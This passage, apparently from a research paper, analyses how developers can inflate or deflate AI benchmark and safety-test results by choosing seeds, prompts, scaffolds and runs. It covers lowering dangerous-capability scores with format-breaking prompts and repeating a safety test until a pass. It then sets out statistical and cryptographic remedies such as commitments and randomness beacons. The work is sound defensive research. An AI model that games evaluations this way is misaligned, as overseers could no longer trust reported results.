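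Three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, so the last three rows are uncertain. Still, a gain of 4.7 points would be more than twice the gap between GPT-6 Astra and the agent ranked just above it. Repeating that test is expensive because each agent may work for up to eight hours on each of the 32 programs.

Some models vary much more than others on the same test. In *When Elo Lies* (2026), MiniMax-M2 got ratings of 1,832, 1,503 and 1,483 in three attempts at the same programming contests, while Kimi K2's ratings stayed within 29 points. *Evaluation is All You Need* (2025) compared 16 seeds on reasoning benchmarks and found that small models with favourable seeds sometimes matched or beat larger ones.

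A developer gains nothing by choosing among seeds if the model's outputs are fully deterministic, since every *pᵢ* is then 0 or 1. Setting the temperature to 0, so that the model always picks its most likely next token, doesn't guarantee deterministic outputs. Bjarnason and colleagues found standard deviations of 1.0 to 1.8 points at temperature 0. Small differences in floating-point arithmetic can change an early token, after which the agent takes different steps.

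Even with deterministic outputs, a developer can choose the rule that extracts the final answer from each reply, and *What FLARE's Published Numbers Actually Measure* (2026) warns that the score can depend on that rule. A developer can also retrain the model. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes repeating the same training recipe with different seeds and testing each resulting model without random sampling. The scores varied about twice as much as the usual error bar would suggest.

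### Why prompts can gain more

A new seed changes which of the uncertain questions the model happens to solve, and over a long test the lucky and unlucky results mostly cancel. A new prompt can change the model's probability of solving a question, and can raise that probability for many questions at once. Suppose a better prompt made the model in the example always solve the 100 questions that it now solves half the time. Its score would rise to 90%. A new seed would give the same score only if the model happened to solve all 100, which is as unlikely as getting heads on 100 coin tosses in a row. Using four times as many questions of the same kind would halve the run-to-run spread from seeds but wouldn't change the advantage of the better prompt.

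Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, measured how much the choice of prompt affects the scores of six small embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. They used language models to help write about 40 reasonable prompts for each of eleven tasks. Trying even a few prompts and keeping the best, which they call "prompt hacking", could raise a score by up to 10 percentage points. One model rose from fifth place to third when it used its best prompts and its rivals kept their defaults. Any of the six could come first if its rivals got their worst prompts, though that requires one party to choose every model's prompts, as in a company's own comparison table. Most of the models' published scores were above the median for the prompts tried.

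Other measurements show how much the effect depends on the model and the test:

- In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), a model trained with a single prompt template scored 0.47 with the worst template, 0.58 on average and 0.65 with the best. For a version built to depend less on wording, the best template was only 0.02 above the average.
- *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2's run-to-run variation was 5 to 18 times smaller than the spread between prompts that hinted at a user's background in different ways. Those prompts differed in content, so neutral rewordings may matter less.
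- On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Messing found only a small effect, with scores from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts. A fifth prompt left out the instruction to answer with a letter, and many replies were cut off before giving an answer.

The fifth MMLU prompt is relevant to tests of dangerous capabilities because a developer may prefer a low score on those tests. A prompt that breaks the answer format can lower the score much further than a good prompt can raise it.

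For AI agents, the developer also chooses the scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and turns its output into actions. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed 22 benchmarks and rated how reliably each ranked the entrants, from 0 to 1. Rankings of fixed combinations of model and scaffold scored at least 0.94, but rankings of the models themselves scored between 0.15 and 0.84. Even unlimited similar tasks would raise the scores for model rankings by at most about 0.10. A developer that tries several scaffolds and reports the best can therefore change which model appears strongest, even on a longer test.

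### A safety test passed on one of ten tries

Safety results vary between runs too. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four small models with five seeds each. At temperature 1, between 13% and 24% of requests led to different verdicts across seeds, such as a refusal in one run and an answer in another. At temperature 0 the range was 5% to 12%, partly because the AI judge was inconsistent.

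Suppose a model has a 1% chance of misbehaving on each prompt, and passes a safety test only if it gets through 200 prompts without misbehaving. It passes with probability 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. If the developer runs ten such tests independently, the model passes at least one with probability 1 − (1 − 0.134)¹⁰, or 76%.

Now compare it with a safe model that passes 95% of the time, which means that it misbehaves on about one prompt in 3,900. A reader thinks at first that the developer's model is equally likely to be either. After one pass on the only test, Bayes' rule gives

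belief that the model is safe = 0.95/(0.95 + 0.134) ≈ 88%.

If the developer ran ten tests and shows one pass, a reader who knows about all ten learns only that at least one succeeded. The safe model would almost always pass at least one, and the unsafe model would do so 76% of the time. The reader's belief that the model is safe should then be 1/(1 + 0.76), or about 57%. A reader who doesn't know about the other nine tests will still put it at 88%.

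| Tests run | Chance that the unsafe model passes at least once | Justified belief in safety after one pass is shown |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 88% |
| 5 | 51% | 66% |
| 10 | 76% | 57% |
| 20 | 94% | 51% |

All ten results together would leave little doubt about whether the model is safe, because the safe model would usually pass nine or ten tests and the unsafe model at most two.

### What readers can do if they know the number of runs

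The simplest remedy is to average all the runs. In the 500-question example, a single run has a standard deviation of 1.0 points, while the average of 20 runs has a standard deviation of 1.0/√20, or about 0.2 points. Picking the best of those 20 runs could instead inflate the score by 1.9 points. If the developer publishes only the best score and the number of runs, a reader who knows σ can subtract *a*(*N*) × σ as a rough correction.

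Averaging repeated runs does not remove the uncertainty that comes from the choice of questions. Zhou and colleagues calculate that unlimited repetition would narrow the interval for performance on new problems by only 14% for their median model. Repetition is more useful for comparing two models on the same questions, because much of the variation in difficulty cancels. On HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems, Wang estimates that averaging reduces the smallest detectable difference from about 8 points to between 2 and 4. In Messing's simulation of a leaderboard with AI judges, averaging over five prompts and three judges instead of using one of each cut the gain from choosing the best of 27 variants by 43%.

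For pass-or-fail tests, the reader can demand a stricter pass mark. Suppose the chance that an unsafe model passes at least one of *N* tests must not exceed α. The Bonferroni correction allows each test a pass probability of α/*N*. The Šidák correction allows 1 − (1 − α)^(1/*N*), which is slightly higher and is exact for independent runs. In the safety example, α is 13.4% and *N* is 10, so the Šidák limit is 1.43% per test. To keep a model that misbehaves 1% of the time within that limit, each test needs 423 prompts instead of 200. One pass out of ten then justifies about 88% belief that the model is safe, the same as one pass on a single test of 200.

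Both corrections require a known limit on the number of tests. E-values suit a developer that wants to stop whenever it likes. An e-value is a non-negative number whose average is at most 1 if the hypothesis under test is true, so a large value is evidence against the hypothesis. To test the hypothesis that a model misbehaves on at least 1% of prompts, start at 1. Multiply by 0.999/0.99 after each good response and by 0.1 after each bad one. If the model misbehaves exactly 1% of the time, the average multiplier is

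0.99 × (0.999/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1,

and if it misbehaves more often, the average is lower. By a theorem called Ville's inequality, the running product then has at most a 5% chance of *ever* reaching 20, however long the developer continues. A model that never misbehaves gets there after 332 prompts. A zero-failure test of fixed length with the same 5% error rate needs 299, so the freedom to stop at any time costs 33 extra prompts.

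This guarantee covers one continuous sequence. A developer that secretly abandons a bad sequence and starts over from 1 is again choosing among runs. If readers know about all the sequences, they can average the e-values, and the average is also a valid e-value. If one sequence reached 20 and nine ended near zero, the average is about 2, which is weak evidence.

### When runs are correlated

The calculations so far assume independent runs, but neighbouring training checkpoints or similar prompts often do well or badly together. If every pair of runs has correlation ρ, the expected gain from choosing the best becomes *a*(*N*) × σ × √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 halves the gain. Correlation also makes averaging less effective. At 0.75, the average of 20 runs still has 87% of the standard deviation of a single run.

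In the safety example, the unsafe model might always misbehave on the same 1% of possible prompts. Repeating the test ten times with the same 200 prompts would then give the same result each time, so the developer would need new prompts to get its 76% chance of a pass. The Bonferroni correction and averaging e-values both remain valid however the runs are correlated. But when the runs are nearly identical, Bonferroni is much stricter than necessary, because it counts ten copies of one test as ten separate chances to pass.

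## What readers can infer from runs that are not shown

A reader who knows how many runs a developer made can correct for selection, but a proof of one run does not reveal that number. Economists have studied a similar problem, in which a seller knows the quality of its goods and chooses what to tell the buyer. Their best-known result, called unravelling, is that a sceptical buyer can learn the quality even if no law forces the seller to disclose it. If unravelling held for AI evaluations, readers could treat every missing result as a bad one, and developers would publish almost everything voluntarily.

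### The unravelling argument

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) explains the argument with boxes of apples. A box holds up to 100 apples. The seller knows how many are inside and cannot lie about the number, because the buyer can count them afterwards. A buyer who sees the label "at least six" concludes that there are exactly six, since a seller with seven would have written "at least seven". If there is no label, the buyer concludes that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by stating the true number. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proves the same result for a salesman who holds several pieces of data and may report them vaguely but never falsely.

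For an AI evaluation, the argument needs four premises:

- The developer has a result.
- It can prove the result at no cost, and cannot forge one.
- Readers know both of these things.
- Readers assume that a silent developer has the worst possible result.

Suppose that a model's score on some test is equally likely to be 60, 75 or 90, and that the developer wants readers to expect as high a score as possible. If nobody published, readers would expect 75, so a developer with a 90 gains by publishing. Once those developers publish, readers know that the silent ones have a 60 or a 75, and expect 67.5 from them. A developer with a 75 then gains by publishing too, and readers expect 60 from anyone who stays silent. Hiding a 60 therefore gains a developer nothing, and readers learn every developer's score. On a test of dangerous capability, developers want readers to expect a low score, so silence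 suggests a high one.

Readers who follow these steps and expect developers to follow them too will arrive at the assumption about silence without any extra suspicion.

### When readers do not know which results exist

If a system card has no score for a biological weapons test, a reader can't tell whether the developer got a worrying result or never ran the test. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information that would cost their firms nothing to release. One explanation is that investors don't know whether the manager has any. Smith, in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, works through a version of Dye's model with three quality levels, which the scores above can represent.

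Suppose that 80% of developers ran the test, and that those with a 60 stay silent. Of every 100 developers, the silent ones are the 20 that never ran it, whose models would average 75, and about 27 that scored 60. The score that readers should expect from a silent developer is

(0.20 × 75 + 0.267 × 60)/(0.20 + 0.267) ≈ 66.4.

Developers that score 75 or 90 still publish, but those that score 60 gain 6.4 points in readers' estimates by withholding the result. This hurts developers that never ran the test, whom readers mark down by 8.6 points because they can't prove they didn't run it. If only half of developers had run the test, readers would expect a score of 71.3 from one that published nothing, and hiding a 60 would gain 11.3 points.

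Repeated runs are a harder case than Dye's model, in which a manager either has information or doesn't. A developer with a verified score has at least one result, and readers want to know whether it has others. Milgrom recognised that unravelling depends on the buyer being able to find this out. In his main model, the buyer can check even the seller's statement "I have reported everything I know". He suggested studying a seller whose number of data points the buyer cannot verify, but did not pursue it.

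Milgrom solved the case where the buyer knows the seller has *N* results but can take in only *k* of them. The seller shows the *k* best, and the buyer assumes the hidden results are no better than the worst one shown. With *N* = 50 and *k* = 1, this case describes the developer from the first section that proves only the best of its fifty runs. But if readers don't know *N*, worst-case reasoning gives no usable answer, because the worst case is a developer that kept trying until it got the score it wanted. A reader who always assumed this would ignore every verified score, including those from developers that ran the test once.

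A known limit on the number of runs would fix this. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) studies a sender who announces one experiment in public and can then run more in private. If readers know that the sender can run at most *t* more, the sender can run *t* uninformative experiments and publish them all, which proves that nothing is hidden. An AI developer could do the same if an outsider held the test and allowed, say, ten sessions. A developer with its own copy of the test and its own GPUs has no limit that readers can know.

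When readers are unsure of the limit, what they infer about unpublished runs depends on the announced result. A developer with an excellent first result has no reason to test again, but one with a middling result would gain by testing again in private and publishing only an improvement. Readers expect this, so if no further result follows a middling one, they count that against the developer. Dai and colleagues show that when readers are uncertain enough about the limit, the sender (here, the developer) cannot do as well as one that could commit to running only one experiment.

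### How many private attempts to assume

Readers who can't observe the number of attempts might be able to infer it from the developer's incentives. *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results* (Henry, 2009) models a case in which this works. The researcher decides in advance how much research to do. Readers can calculate how much would be worth doing, and they assume that any results missing from the report are unfavorable. The researcher therefore discloses everything, but has to do more research than if readers could observe the amount.

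Felgenhauer and Schulte (2014), in *Strategic Private Experimentation*, point out that Henry's result requires the sender to fix the amount of research beforehand. But a developer can look at each evaluation score before deciding whether to run another. Readers may then be able to predict the developer's stopping rule, but not how many runs it made.

Their own model has two equally likely possibilities, which here can stand for an AI model being good or bad. Each run costs *c* and gives the right verdict with probability *p*. The developer gains *U* if it persuades readers that the model is good, and it can hide as many unfavourable runs as it likes. A favourable result is informative only if a developer with a bad model would sometimes give up before getting one. A bad model gets a favourable verdict with probability 1 − *p*, so one more run is worth its cost whenever (1 − *p*)*U* exceeds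 *c*. In that case nobody gives up, every developer eventually has a favourable result to show, and readers learn nothing from it.

The table gives the outcomes for *p* = 7/8, when one favourable result is enough to persuade readers if they believe it.

| Gain from persuading readers, as a multiple of the cost of a run | When the developer gives up | Justified belief that the model is good after one favourable result |
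|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4.6 | After one failure | 87.5% |
| 4.6 to 7.1 | After two failures | 81% |
| 7.1 to 8 | After three or more failures | Between 50% and 75% |
| Above 8 | Never | 50% |

The published evidence is identical in every row, but it is less convincing when the developer has more at stake or can run tests more cheaply. Felgenhauer and Schulte give this as a reason why a small environmental group can be more persuasive than a big firm with the same evidence. Readers can ask for several favourable results instead of one, but the number has to exceed (1 − *p*)*U*/*c*. If the gain is 1,000 times the cost of a run, readers need more than 125 favourable results, and if runs are free, no number is enough.

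AI evaluations are close to the free end of this range, because a run may cost a few dollars and a successful release may be worth millions. A stricter test can offset the low cost of retrying. If a bad model passes by luck only once in a million runs, retrying until it passes loses money on average unless the gain is more than a million times the cost of a run. But this analysis assumes that runs are independent and have a fixed chance of success, so it describes a search for a lucky seed better than a search for a better prompt.

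### Whether costly proofs deter selection

Grossman notes that unravelling fails when disclosure is costly. In a standard model that Smith presents, a firm discloses only if doing so would raise investors' estimate above what they would assume from silence by at least the cost of disclosing. Suppose scores are spread evenly between 60 and 90, and proving a score costs a developer the equivalent of two points. Developers who score below 64 then stay silent. Readers assume that silent developers scored 62 on average, so publishing is worth the cost only for a score of 64 or more.

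At Solberg's prices, a proof costs too little to excuse a commercial developer for not reporting a run. Other drawbacks of reporting may be more serious. One of Smith's examples is giving competitors useful information, which a published score can do even if the proof reveals nothing else.

Expensive proofs could deter selection, but only if the developer had to prove every attempt. In the table's model, suppose that persuading readers is worth 300 times the cost of an ordinary run, and that a proof costs 45 times as much as a run. If every attempt needs a proof, each attempt costs as much as 46 runs, and persuading readers is worth about 6.5 times that. The developer therefore gives up after two failures, and a favourable result justifies 81% belief.

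If only the winning run needs a proof, each failure costs the developer just 1 unit, so it keeps trying until it wins. The favourable result then gives readers no reason to go above the 50% they started with. Raising the price of a proof to 200 units wouldn't change this, since a win would still bring in 100 units and the next attempt would still cost 1. Systems that let a provider "predict, then prove" put it in this position. To charge for every attempt, an outsider has to control something the developer needs each time, such as secret test questions that only an enclave can decrypt.

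### How people respond in practice

Even where readers can in theory see through selection, they have to do the reasoning. *Persuasion Bias in Science* (2023) tested this in a laboratory game between a researcher and an evaluator. The researcher wanted the evaluator's approval and could use private information to manipulate which sample went into a study. Researchers behaved as the theory predicts. Evaluators departed from it significantly, though changing the game's conditions mostly had the predicted effects. Researchers always benefited from being able to manipulate the sample.

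This is only indirect evidence about missing runs, because the experiment concerned selected samples rather than undisclosed results. Still, it gives little reason to expect people who glance at a benchmark table to work out the developer's incentives, estimate the number of hidden runs and discount the score.

According to Smith, company managers disclose bad news more often than models of voluntary disclosure predict, perhaps because they fear lawsuits or want a reputation for being forthcoming. Reputation could also discourage AI developers from reporting selectively, since they publish new scores with every release, but only if outsiders have some chance of discovering what a developer left out.

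### When a selected result is more informative

Selection doesn't always leave readers worse informed. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021), in *Strategic sample selection*, compare the highest results from a larger set with the same number of results taken at random. The University of Copenhagen's *Strategic Sample Selection Benefitting a Decision Maker* includes the example of an examiner who lets a candidate choose which questions to answer. A poor answer is stronger evidence against the candidate if the candidate chose the question than if it was picked at random.

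Suppose each test score is the model's true average plus normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ. The best of 20 runs is then 1.87σ too high on average, but its standard deviation is only about 0.53σ. A reader who knows that a score is the best of 20 can subtract 1.87σ and get an estimate nearly twice as precise as one ordinary run would give.

In general, whether selection helps or harms the reader depends on the reverse hazard rate of the noise, *f*(*x*)/*F*(*x*), where *F*(*x*) is the probability that the noise is at most *x* and *f*(*x*) is its density. Selection always helps if the logarithm of this ratio is concave in *x*, as it is for normal noise, and always harms if it is convex. The Gumbel distribution, which the 2017 version by Di Tillio and colleagues uses as its benchmark, is the boundary between the two cases. The best of *N* Gumbel draws is higher on average than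 a single draw but exactly as spread out. When the noise has much thicker tails, the best result often reflects an extreme noise draw, and selection can make it less informative.

Seed-to-seed noise in AI evaluations looks favourable on this count, since it was roughly normal in most of the set-ups Bjarnason and colleagues tested. But the reader has to know that the developer selected the result, and from how many runs. Someone who thinks one run and a hundred runs are equally likely doesn't know whether to subtract nothing or 2.51σ, and that uncertainty is larger than the noise in a single run. The comparison is also with only one random run. Averaging all 20 of the developer's runs would give a standard deviation of 0.22σ, so the developer is still withholding most of what it knows.

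### Whether a duty to disclose discourages testing

If readers can't work out what is missing, a regulator could require developers to disclose every result. The main objection is that developers can't disclose results from tests they never ran, so the requirement could discourage testing. Matthews and Postlewaite raised this objection in 1985, and Shavell (1994) and Polinsky and Shavell (2012) later took up the question. When disclosure is voluntary, sceptical readers hold silence against a developer, which gives it a reason to test and publish. If disclosure is mandatory and everyone complies, readers can infer that a silent developer has no results. They then have no reason to suspect it of hiding bad ones, so it can safely choose not to test.

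*Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2022) shows how this can harm the regulator as well. In the model, a company can test a product at no cost until a deadline, and a regulator decides whether the product stays on the market. Both want it withdrawn if it is certainly dangerous, but the regulator is more cautious.

In an illustrative example, the company and the regulator both start out 80% confident that the product is safe. The regulator will withdraw it if confidence falls below 70%, and the company only if it falls below 30%. By the deadline, testing proves a safe product safe 80% of the time and a dangerous one dangerous 50% of the time. If testing proves nothing, confidence falls to about 62%, because it would usually have proved a safe product safe.

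If the regulator can watch, the company stops testing when confidence reaches 70%, because it would lose the product if the inconclusive record grew longer. By then it has caught about a third of dangerous products. If it tests in private, it continues to the deadline, reports any danger it finds, and catches half of the dangerous products, which leaves both the company and the regulator better off. Felgenhauer and Loerke (2017), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Private Experimentation*, find a similar benefit in a model where the sender also designs the experiments. In that model, private experimentation persuades readers less often than public experimentation but gives them better information.

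The advantage disappears when the company is nearly as cautious as the regulator. If the company's own threshold were 60%, it would test until the deadline whether or not its results were private, and privacy would only let it hide an inconclusive record that the regulator would have acted on. The argument for privacy also assumes the company will act on what it finds. It applies better to exploratory tests for dangerous capabilities than to repeated benchmark runs, where a duty to disclose would mostly discourage runs in search of a lucky score.

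Restrictions on private runs can also lead people to commit fraud. Felgenhauer (2021), in *Experimentation and Manipulation with Preregistration*, models a researcher who must register a single experiment in advance and can fake a positive result at some cost. Felgenhauer measures quality as the chance of publishing a true claim minus the chance of publishing a false one. In a numerical example, a researcher without the restriction runs up to four experiments before giving up, for a quality of 0.204. With the restriction, the researcher runs one experiment and fakes the result if it fails, and quality falls to 0. Verified runs would prevent faking, and the single registered experiment would then give a quality of 0.3.

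Grossman argues that when a disclosure law is very broad, sellers protect themselves from lawsuits by disclosing so much material, much of it irrelevant, that buyers can no longer find what matters. A developer that published every debugging run could similarly make a worrying result hard to find, so a disclosure duty needs to define which runs it covers.

One way to avoid discouraging tests is to change what happens when there is no evidence. In Herresthal's model, a company has nothing to lose by testing, even when the regulator can observe the tests, if the regulator is already inclined to withdraw the product. A rule that bars release until the developer supplies evidence would have much the same effect.

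The other is to require the tests as well as the disclosure, so that the developer can't choose to remain ignorant. Such a requirement is hard to enforce. Herresthal notes that drug companies often fail to carry out studies that regulators request as a condition of approval, and that regulators may have no sanction short of taking the drug off the market, which can harm patients. A regulator has more leverage before release, when it can withhold permission. The regulator would also have to specify how much elicitation the tests require, or a developer could comply by running weak tests.

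## Committing to an evaluation before it is run

A duty to disclose applies after the developer knows its results. A developer can also decide what to run and report before any result exists, and leave evidence of that decision. If outsiders can check that the plan came first, the developer can't choose a metric or pass mark to suit the scores. The usual tool is a commitment, a short value that the developer publishes in advance to fix the evaluation plan while keeping it secret until a later reveal.

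### Hiding and binding

A commitment must be hiding, meaning nobody can work out the message from the published value, and binding, meaning the developer can't later pass off a different message as the original. Hiding lets a developer keep its prompts or test questions secret until the run is over.

The usual construction is a salted hash. To commit to a plan *m*, the developer draws a long random number *s*, called the salt, and publishes

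*c* = H(*s* ‖ *m*),

where H is a hash function such as SHA-256 and ‖ means joining two strings end to end. To open the commitment, the developer publishes *s* and *m*, and anyone can recompute the hash and compare it with *c*. Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff (2026), in *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party*, use this construction with a 32-byte salt to commit to the contents of private datasets, such as secret AI benchmarks.

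The commitment is binding because, to open the same *c* in two different ways, a developer would have to find two inputs with the same hash. Hiding depends on the salt, since without it an outsider could hash every likely message and look for a match. If a grader commits to a whole-number score from 0 to 100, there are only 101 messages to try. A plan built from public benchmarks and common settings may be guessable too.

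### Showing when the plan existed

A hash does not show when it was made. A developer could run a test, write a plan that fits the result, hash the plan, and claim to have made the hash a month earlier. A reader who checks the hash can confirm only that it matches the plan.

Some recent studies acknowledge that only their own records show when they froze their plans. *What Does a Harness Repair?* (2026) gives the hash of its plan and the time it was frozen, to the second, but the only record of that time is in the researchers' private repository. *LuthorSQL* (2026), an evaluation of a model that turns questions into database queries, also relies on its researchers' own records, and it discloses that one plan first entered the repository together with its results.

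*Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) relies on timestamps from git, a program that tracks versions of files, and describes them as immutable. But git takes the time from the clock on the user's computer, which the user can set to any time. The researchers also wrote a script to block publication of any result that lacked an earlier plan, but later found that nobody had connected it.

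A third party can date the hash. Under the RFC 3161 standard, the developer sends the hash to a timestamp authority, which adds the time and signs both. The authority never sees the plan. The developer can also enter the hash in a public log, or use OpenTimestamps, a service that anchors hashes in the Bitcoin blockchain. A dishonest authority could backdate a hash, so in the scheme by Karamuk and colleagues, several independent servers register each commitment. The reader decides beforehand which servers' receipts to require, so backdating works only if all those servers collude.

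A timestamp shows that the plan existed by a certain time, but not that the run came afterwards. The developer could run the test on Monday, timestamp a plan on Tuesday and publish Monday's result on Wednesday. Ruling this out requires the run to depend on something that nobody knew until after the timestamp.

### Taking the seed out of the developer's hands

A randomness beacon is a public service that issues unpredictable numbers on a fixed schedule. NIST's beacon issues one every minute, and drand, which several organisations run jointly, issues one every three seconds. The developer names in its plan a beacon value due after the timestamp, and the seed for the run is

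seed = H(*c* ‖ *R*),

where *R* is that value. Including *c* gives every plan its own seed, even if many developers use the same *R*. Karamuk and colleagues choose their audit samples in a similar way, following a method that NIST describes for its beacon.

For example, suppose the seed is the last three digits of 31*c* + 17*R*, a simple stand-in for the hash function. At noon the developer timestamps the commitment *c* = 412, and its plan names the beacon value *R* due at 2 p.m., which turns out to be 873. Since 31 × 412 + 17 × 873 = 27,613, the seed is 613. Once the developer opens the commitment, readers can repeat the calculation and reject a result from any other seed. A real hash has so many possible seeds that the developer could not have run the right one in advance.

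If the developer can choose the seed it writes into the plan, the commitment does little to prevent a lucky pass. The developer of the earlier unsafe model, which passes a safety test 13% of the time, could try seeds in private until one passed, which would take seven or eight attempts on average. It could then commit to that seed and be certain of a pass. If the seed comes from the beacon instead, the model's chance of passing is 13% again.

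The developer must not be able to influence *R*. Some schemes combine random numbers from several participants, who first commit to their numbers and then reveal them. The last participant to reveal can work out the result beforehand and withhold its number if it dislikes that result. *Cryptocurrency Smart Contracts for Distributed Consensus of Public Randomness* (2019) calls this hitting the reset button, and discusses deposits and loss of reputation as deterrents. With drand, any large enough group of members can produce the value, and only one value is valid, so a single member gains nothing by withholding.

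*Interactive Proofs of Proximity for Model Evaluation* (2026) suggests a lottery draw as another source of randomness. The draw is "unbiasable" in the economic sense that nobody has a feasible and worthwhile way to steer the outcome. A lottery that is safe enough for a minor benchmark may therefore not be safe enough for a test that decides a major release.

The method also requires that the seed fully determine the run. Otherwise the developer could repeat the run with the prescribed seed and keep the best result. The integer arithmetic in proof systems meets this requirement. An enclave that uses floating-point arithmetic would need tightly controlled software and hardware, or a limit on how many times it can start.

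In *Does the way we write a theory change the program*, Panossian (2026) studied whether the format of a prompt affects the programs that two language models write. The study had 16 blocks, and one random bit per block decided which of two slots got which format. To get these bits, Panossian timestamped the full plan, waited for a NIST beacon value named in advance, hashed it together with the plan's digest, and used the first 16 bits of the result. The plan allowed no substitute value and no second draw.

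The beacon did not control the models' sampling. The models ran at temperature 1 on a provider's servers, and Panossian notes that nobody can independently prove how many times the provider executed each request. The results passed only 19 of the plan's 108 criterion checks, and Panossian reports that neither hypothesis was supported.

### From commitment to checked result

With a timestamp and a beacon, commit-then-reveal works as follows:

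1. The developer writes the plan, draws a salt and computes *c*.
2. It obtains a timestamp for *c* and publishes both, with a public label for the claim under test and a deadline for opening the commitment.
3. The beacon issues *R*, and the developer computes the seed.
4. The developer makes the run and generates a proof or attestation of it.
5. By the deadline, it publishes the plan, the salt, the result and the evidence.
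6. Readers recompute *c* and the seed, check the timestamp, and confirm that the model, test and code in the evidence match the plan. They then apply the plan's pass mark.

The commitment is needed because a developer could otherwise run the evaluation fifty times and report the best run with perfect evidence. Evidence of the run is also needed, since the developer could follow the first three steps honestly and then invent a score.

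The procedure is only as strict as the plan. The programmer sk8ordie84, in *Why ML accuracy numbers are unfalsifiable*, describes trying to reproduce a published score of 67% on HumanEval, the programming test, and getting 54%. The developers had named the metric and the dataset and published the hash of the model. They had not specified whether they used the original 164 problems or a cleaned set of 161, or which temperature and seed. Each missing detail gives a developer something to choose after seeing the results:

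| The plan should fix | Otherwise the developer can |
|---|---|
| Model hash | Test several checkpoints and name the best |
| Test and version | Score the model on two versions and report the higher score |
| Test items | Drop questions the model got wrong as "mislabelled" |
| Prompt and tools | Report whichever set-up worked best |
| Sampling settings | Try several temperatures |
| Grader | Switch to a more lenient judge or a different rule for extracting answers |
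| Number of runs | Keep adding runs until the average looks good |
| Retry rule | Call bad runs technical failures and repeat only those |
| Metric | Calculate several and report the most flattering |
| Pass mark | Set it just below the score |

If a plan specifies only "the standard prompt", the evaluator can still choose among prompts. It is safest to commit to the hash of the complete evaluation code, including the prompts and the grader, because details that look minor can determine the result. In *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation*, Bronder (2026) had a model play a text adventure and declare whether the quest was complete or unreachable. When Bronder added a third option, "incomplete", firm verdicts on the same four games fell from 38 to 7 out of 40.

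Even a detailed plan may need interpretation. Under Panossian's plan, a stage of the study was invalid if it failed certain integrity checks, one of which allowed only one attempt per run. In the second stage, a local program timed out and three steps had to be rerun, which broke that limit. Panossian still treated the stage as valid because the fault had not affected the data. The decision seems reasonable, and it did not turn a failure into a success, but it departs from the plan as written. Readers can see this only because Panossian published the original plan unaltered.

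### Filing many commitments and opening one

Binding stops a developer from opening one commitment in two ways, but the developer can still make ten commitments to the same plan. If each uses a different salt, each has a different value of *c* and therefore a different seed. The developer can run all ten and open only the one with the best result. Because the commitments hide their contents, outsiders can't tell that the other nine concern the same test. The unsafe model then has a 76% chance of at least one pass, the same as without commitments.

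Karamuk and colleagues calculate the effect for a company that must show auditors a random sample of a private dataset. Suppose that 10 of the dataset's 1,000 items are bad and the sample contains 100 items. A single random sample misses all the bad items 35% of the time. If the company secretly draws five samples and shows the best, it escapes detection 88% of the time.

The remedy is to allow only one live commitment per claim. In the scheme of Karamuk and colleagues, each commitment has a public name consisting of the signer's key, a stream and a sequence number, and servers reject a second commitment under the same name. The reader chooses the name and the required servers in advance. A valid result needs receipts from all of those servers, so one honest server is enough to enforce the limit. For an AI evaluation, the name could identify the developer, the model release and the test,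 while the rest of the plan stays secret.

Signing keys are free, so a developer could file a second plan under a new key, or describe another checkpoint as a different model. Someone other than the developer, such as a regulator or the benchmark's maintainer, therefore has to assign the names and tie each key to a known organisation. Karamuk and colleagues plan to use their system in a benchmark run by invited institutions, each with one identity.

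A developer with good reason to file more than one plan can register them all under one name and report every result. *Testing Frontier Large Language Models' Physics Literacy in Parallel Physical Worlds* (2026) lists all five of its locked plans, including two that were later replaced with versions using a different prompt. Readers can see that the headline results come from the revised versions. If the number of commitments has a known limit above one, readers can also apply the Šidák correction described earlier.

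### Leaving a bad result unopened

Once the beacon value is published, the developer can finish the run and see the result before anyone else. If the result is bad, the developer can leave the commitment unopened and claim that the run crashed. To prevent this, a commitment not opened by the deadline should count as a failure. On a test for a dangerous capability, that means treating the model as if it had the capability.

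A developer won't forward the receipts for a plan it wants to hide, so readers need another way to find unopened commitments. Karamuk and colleagues therefore have the reader query the servers directly for any commitment stored under the agreed name. If there is one, the developer has to produce complete evidence for it or fail the audit.

This rule also restores a premise of the unravelling argument. When there is a public commitment with a deadline, readers know that there should be a result, so they can treat silence as bad news.

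The drawback is that honest failures count too. Karamuk and colleagues tested their system with three servers, some artificial delays and only a few seconds to register. With one way of choosing the beacon value, all three servers accepted the commitment in just 39 of 70 trials. With a better method, they all accepted it in 126 of 140. Naming a beacon value that is due hours later would give developers more time to register.

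Crashes during the run are easier to excuse if the seed fully determines the result, because every complete run then gives the same score and the developer can restart as often as necessary. The developer can also publicly withdraw a plan before the beacon value appears, since it doesn't yet know how that run would turn out. Panossian disclosed three abandoned attempts to seal the plan, which readers could not have discovered from the final timestamp.

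### Rehearsing in private

A developer can also try many prompts in hundreds of private runs, commit once to the prompt that scored best, and open the commitment on time, all without breaking a rule. A fresh seed removes part of the resulting gain in score, and a short calculation shows how much.

Suppose that the developer tries *N* prompts once each. Write the private score of prompt *k* as

μ + *A*ₖ + *L*ₖ,

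where μ is the average over all prompts, *A*ₖ is the prompt's advantage on this test, and *L*ₖ is the luck of the seed. If *A* and *L* are independent and normally distributed with standard deviations τ and σ, the best private score is on average *a*(*N*) × √(τ² + σ²) above μ, where *a*(*N*) is the same factor as before. When the developer commits to the winning prompt and runs it with a fresh seed, the luck does not carry over:

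expected score of the committed run = μ + *a*(*N*) × τ²/√(τ² + σ²).

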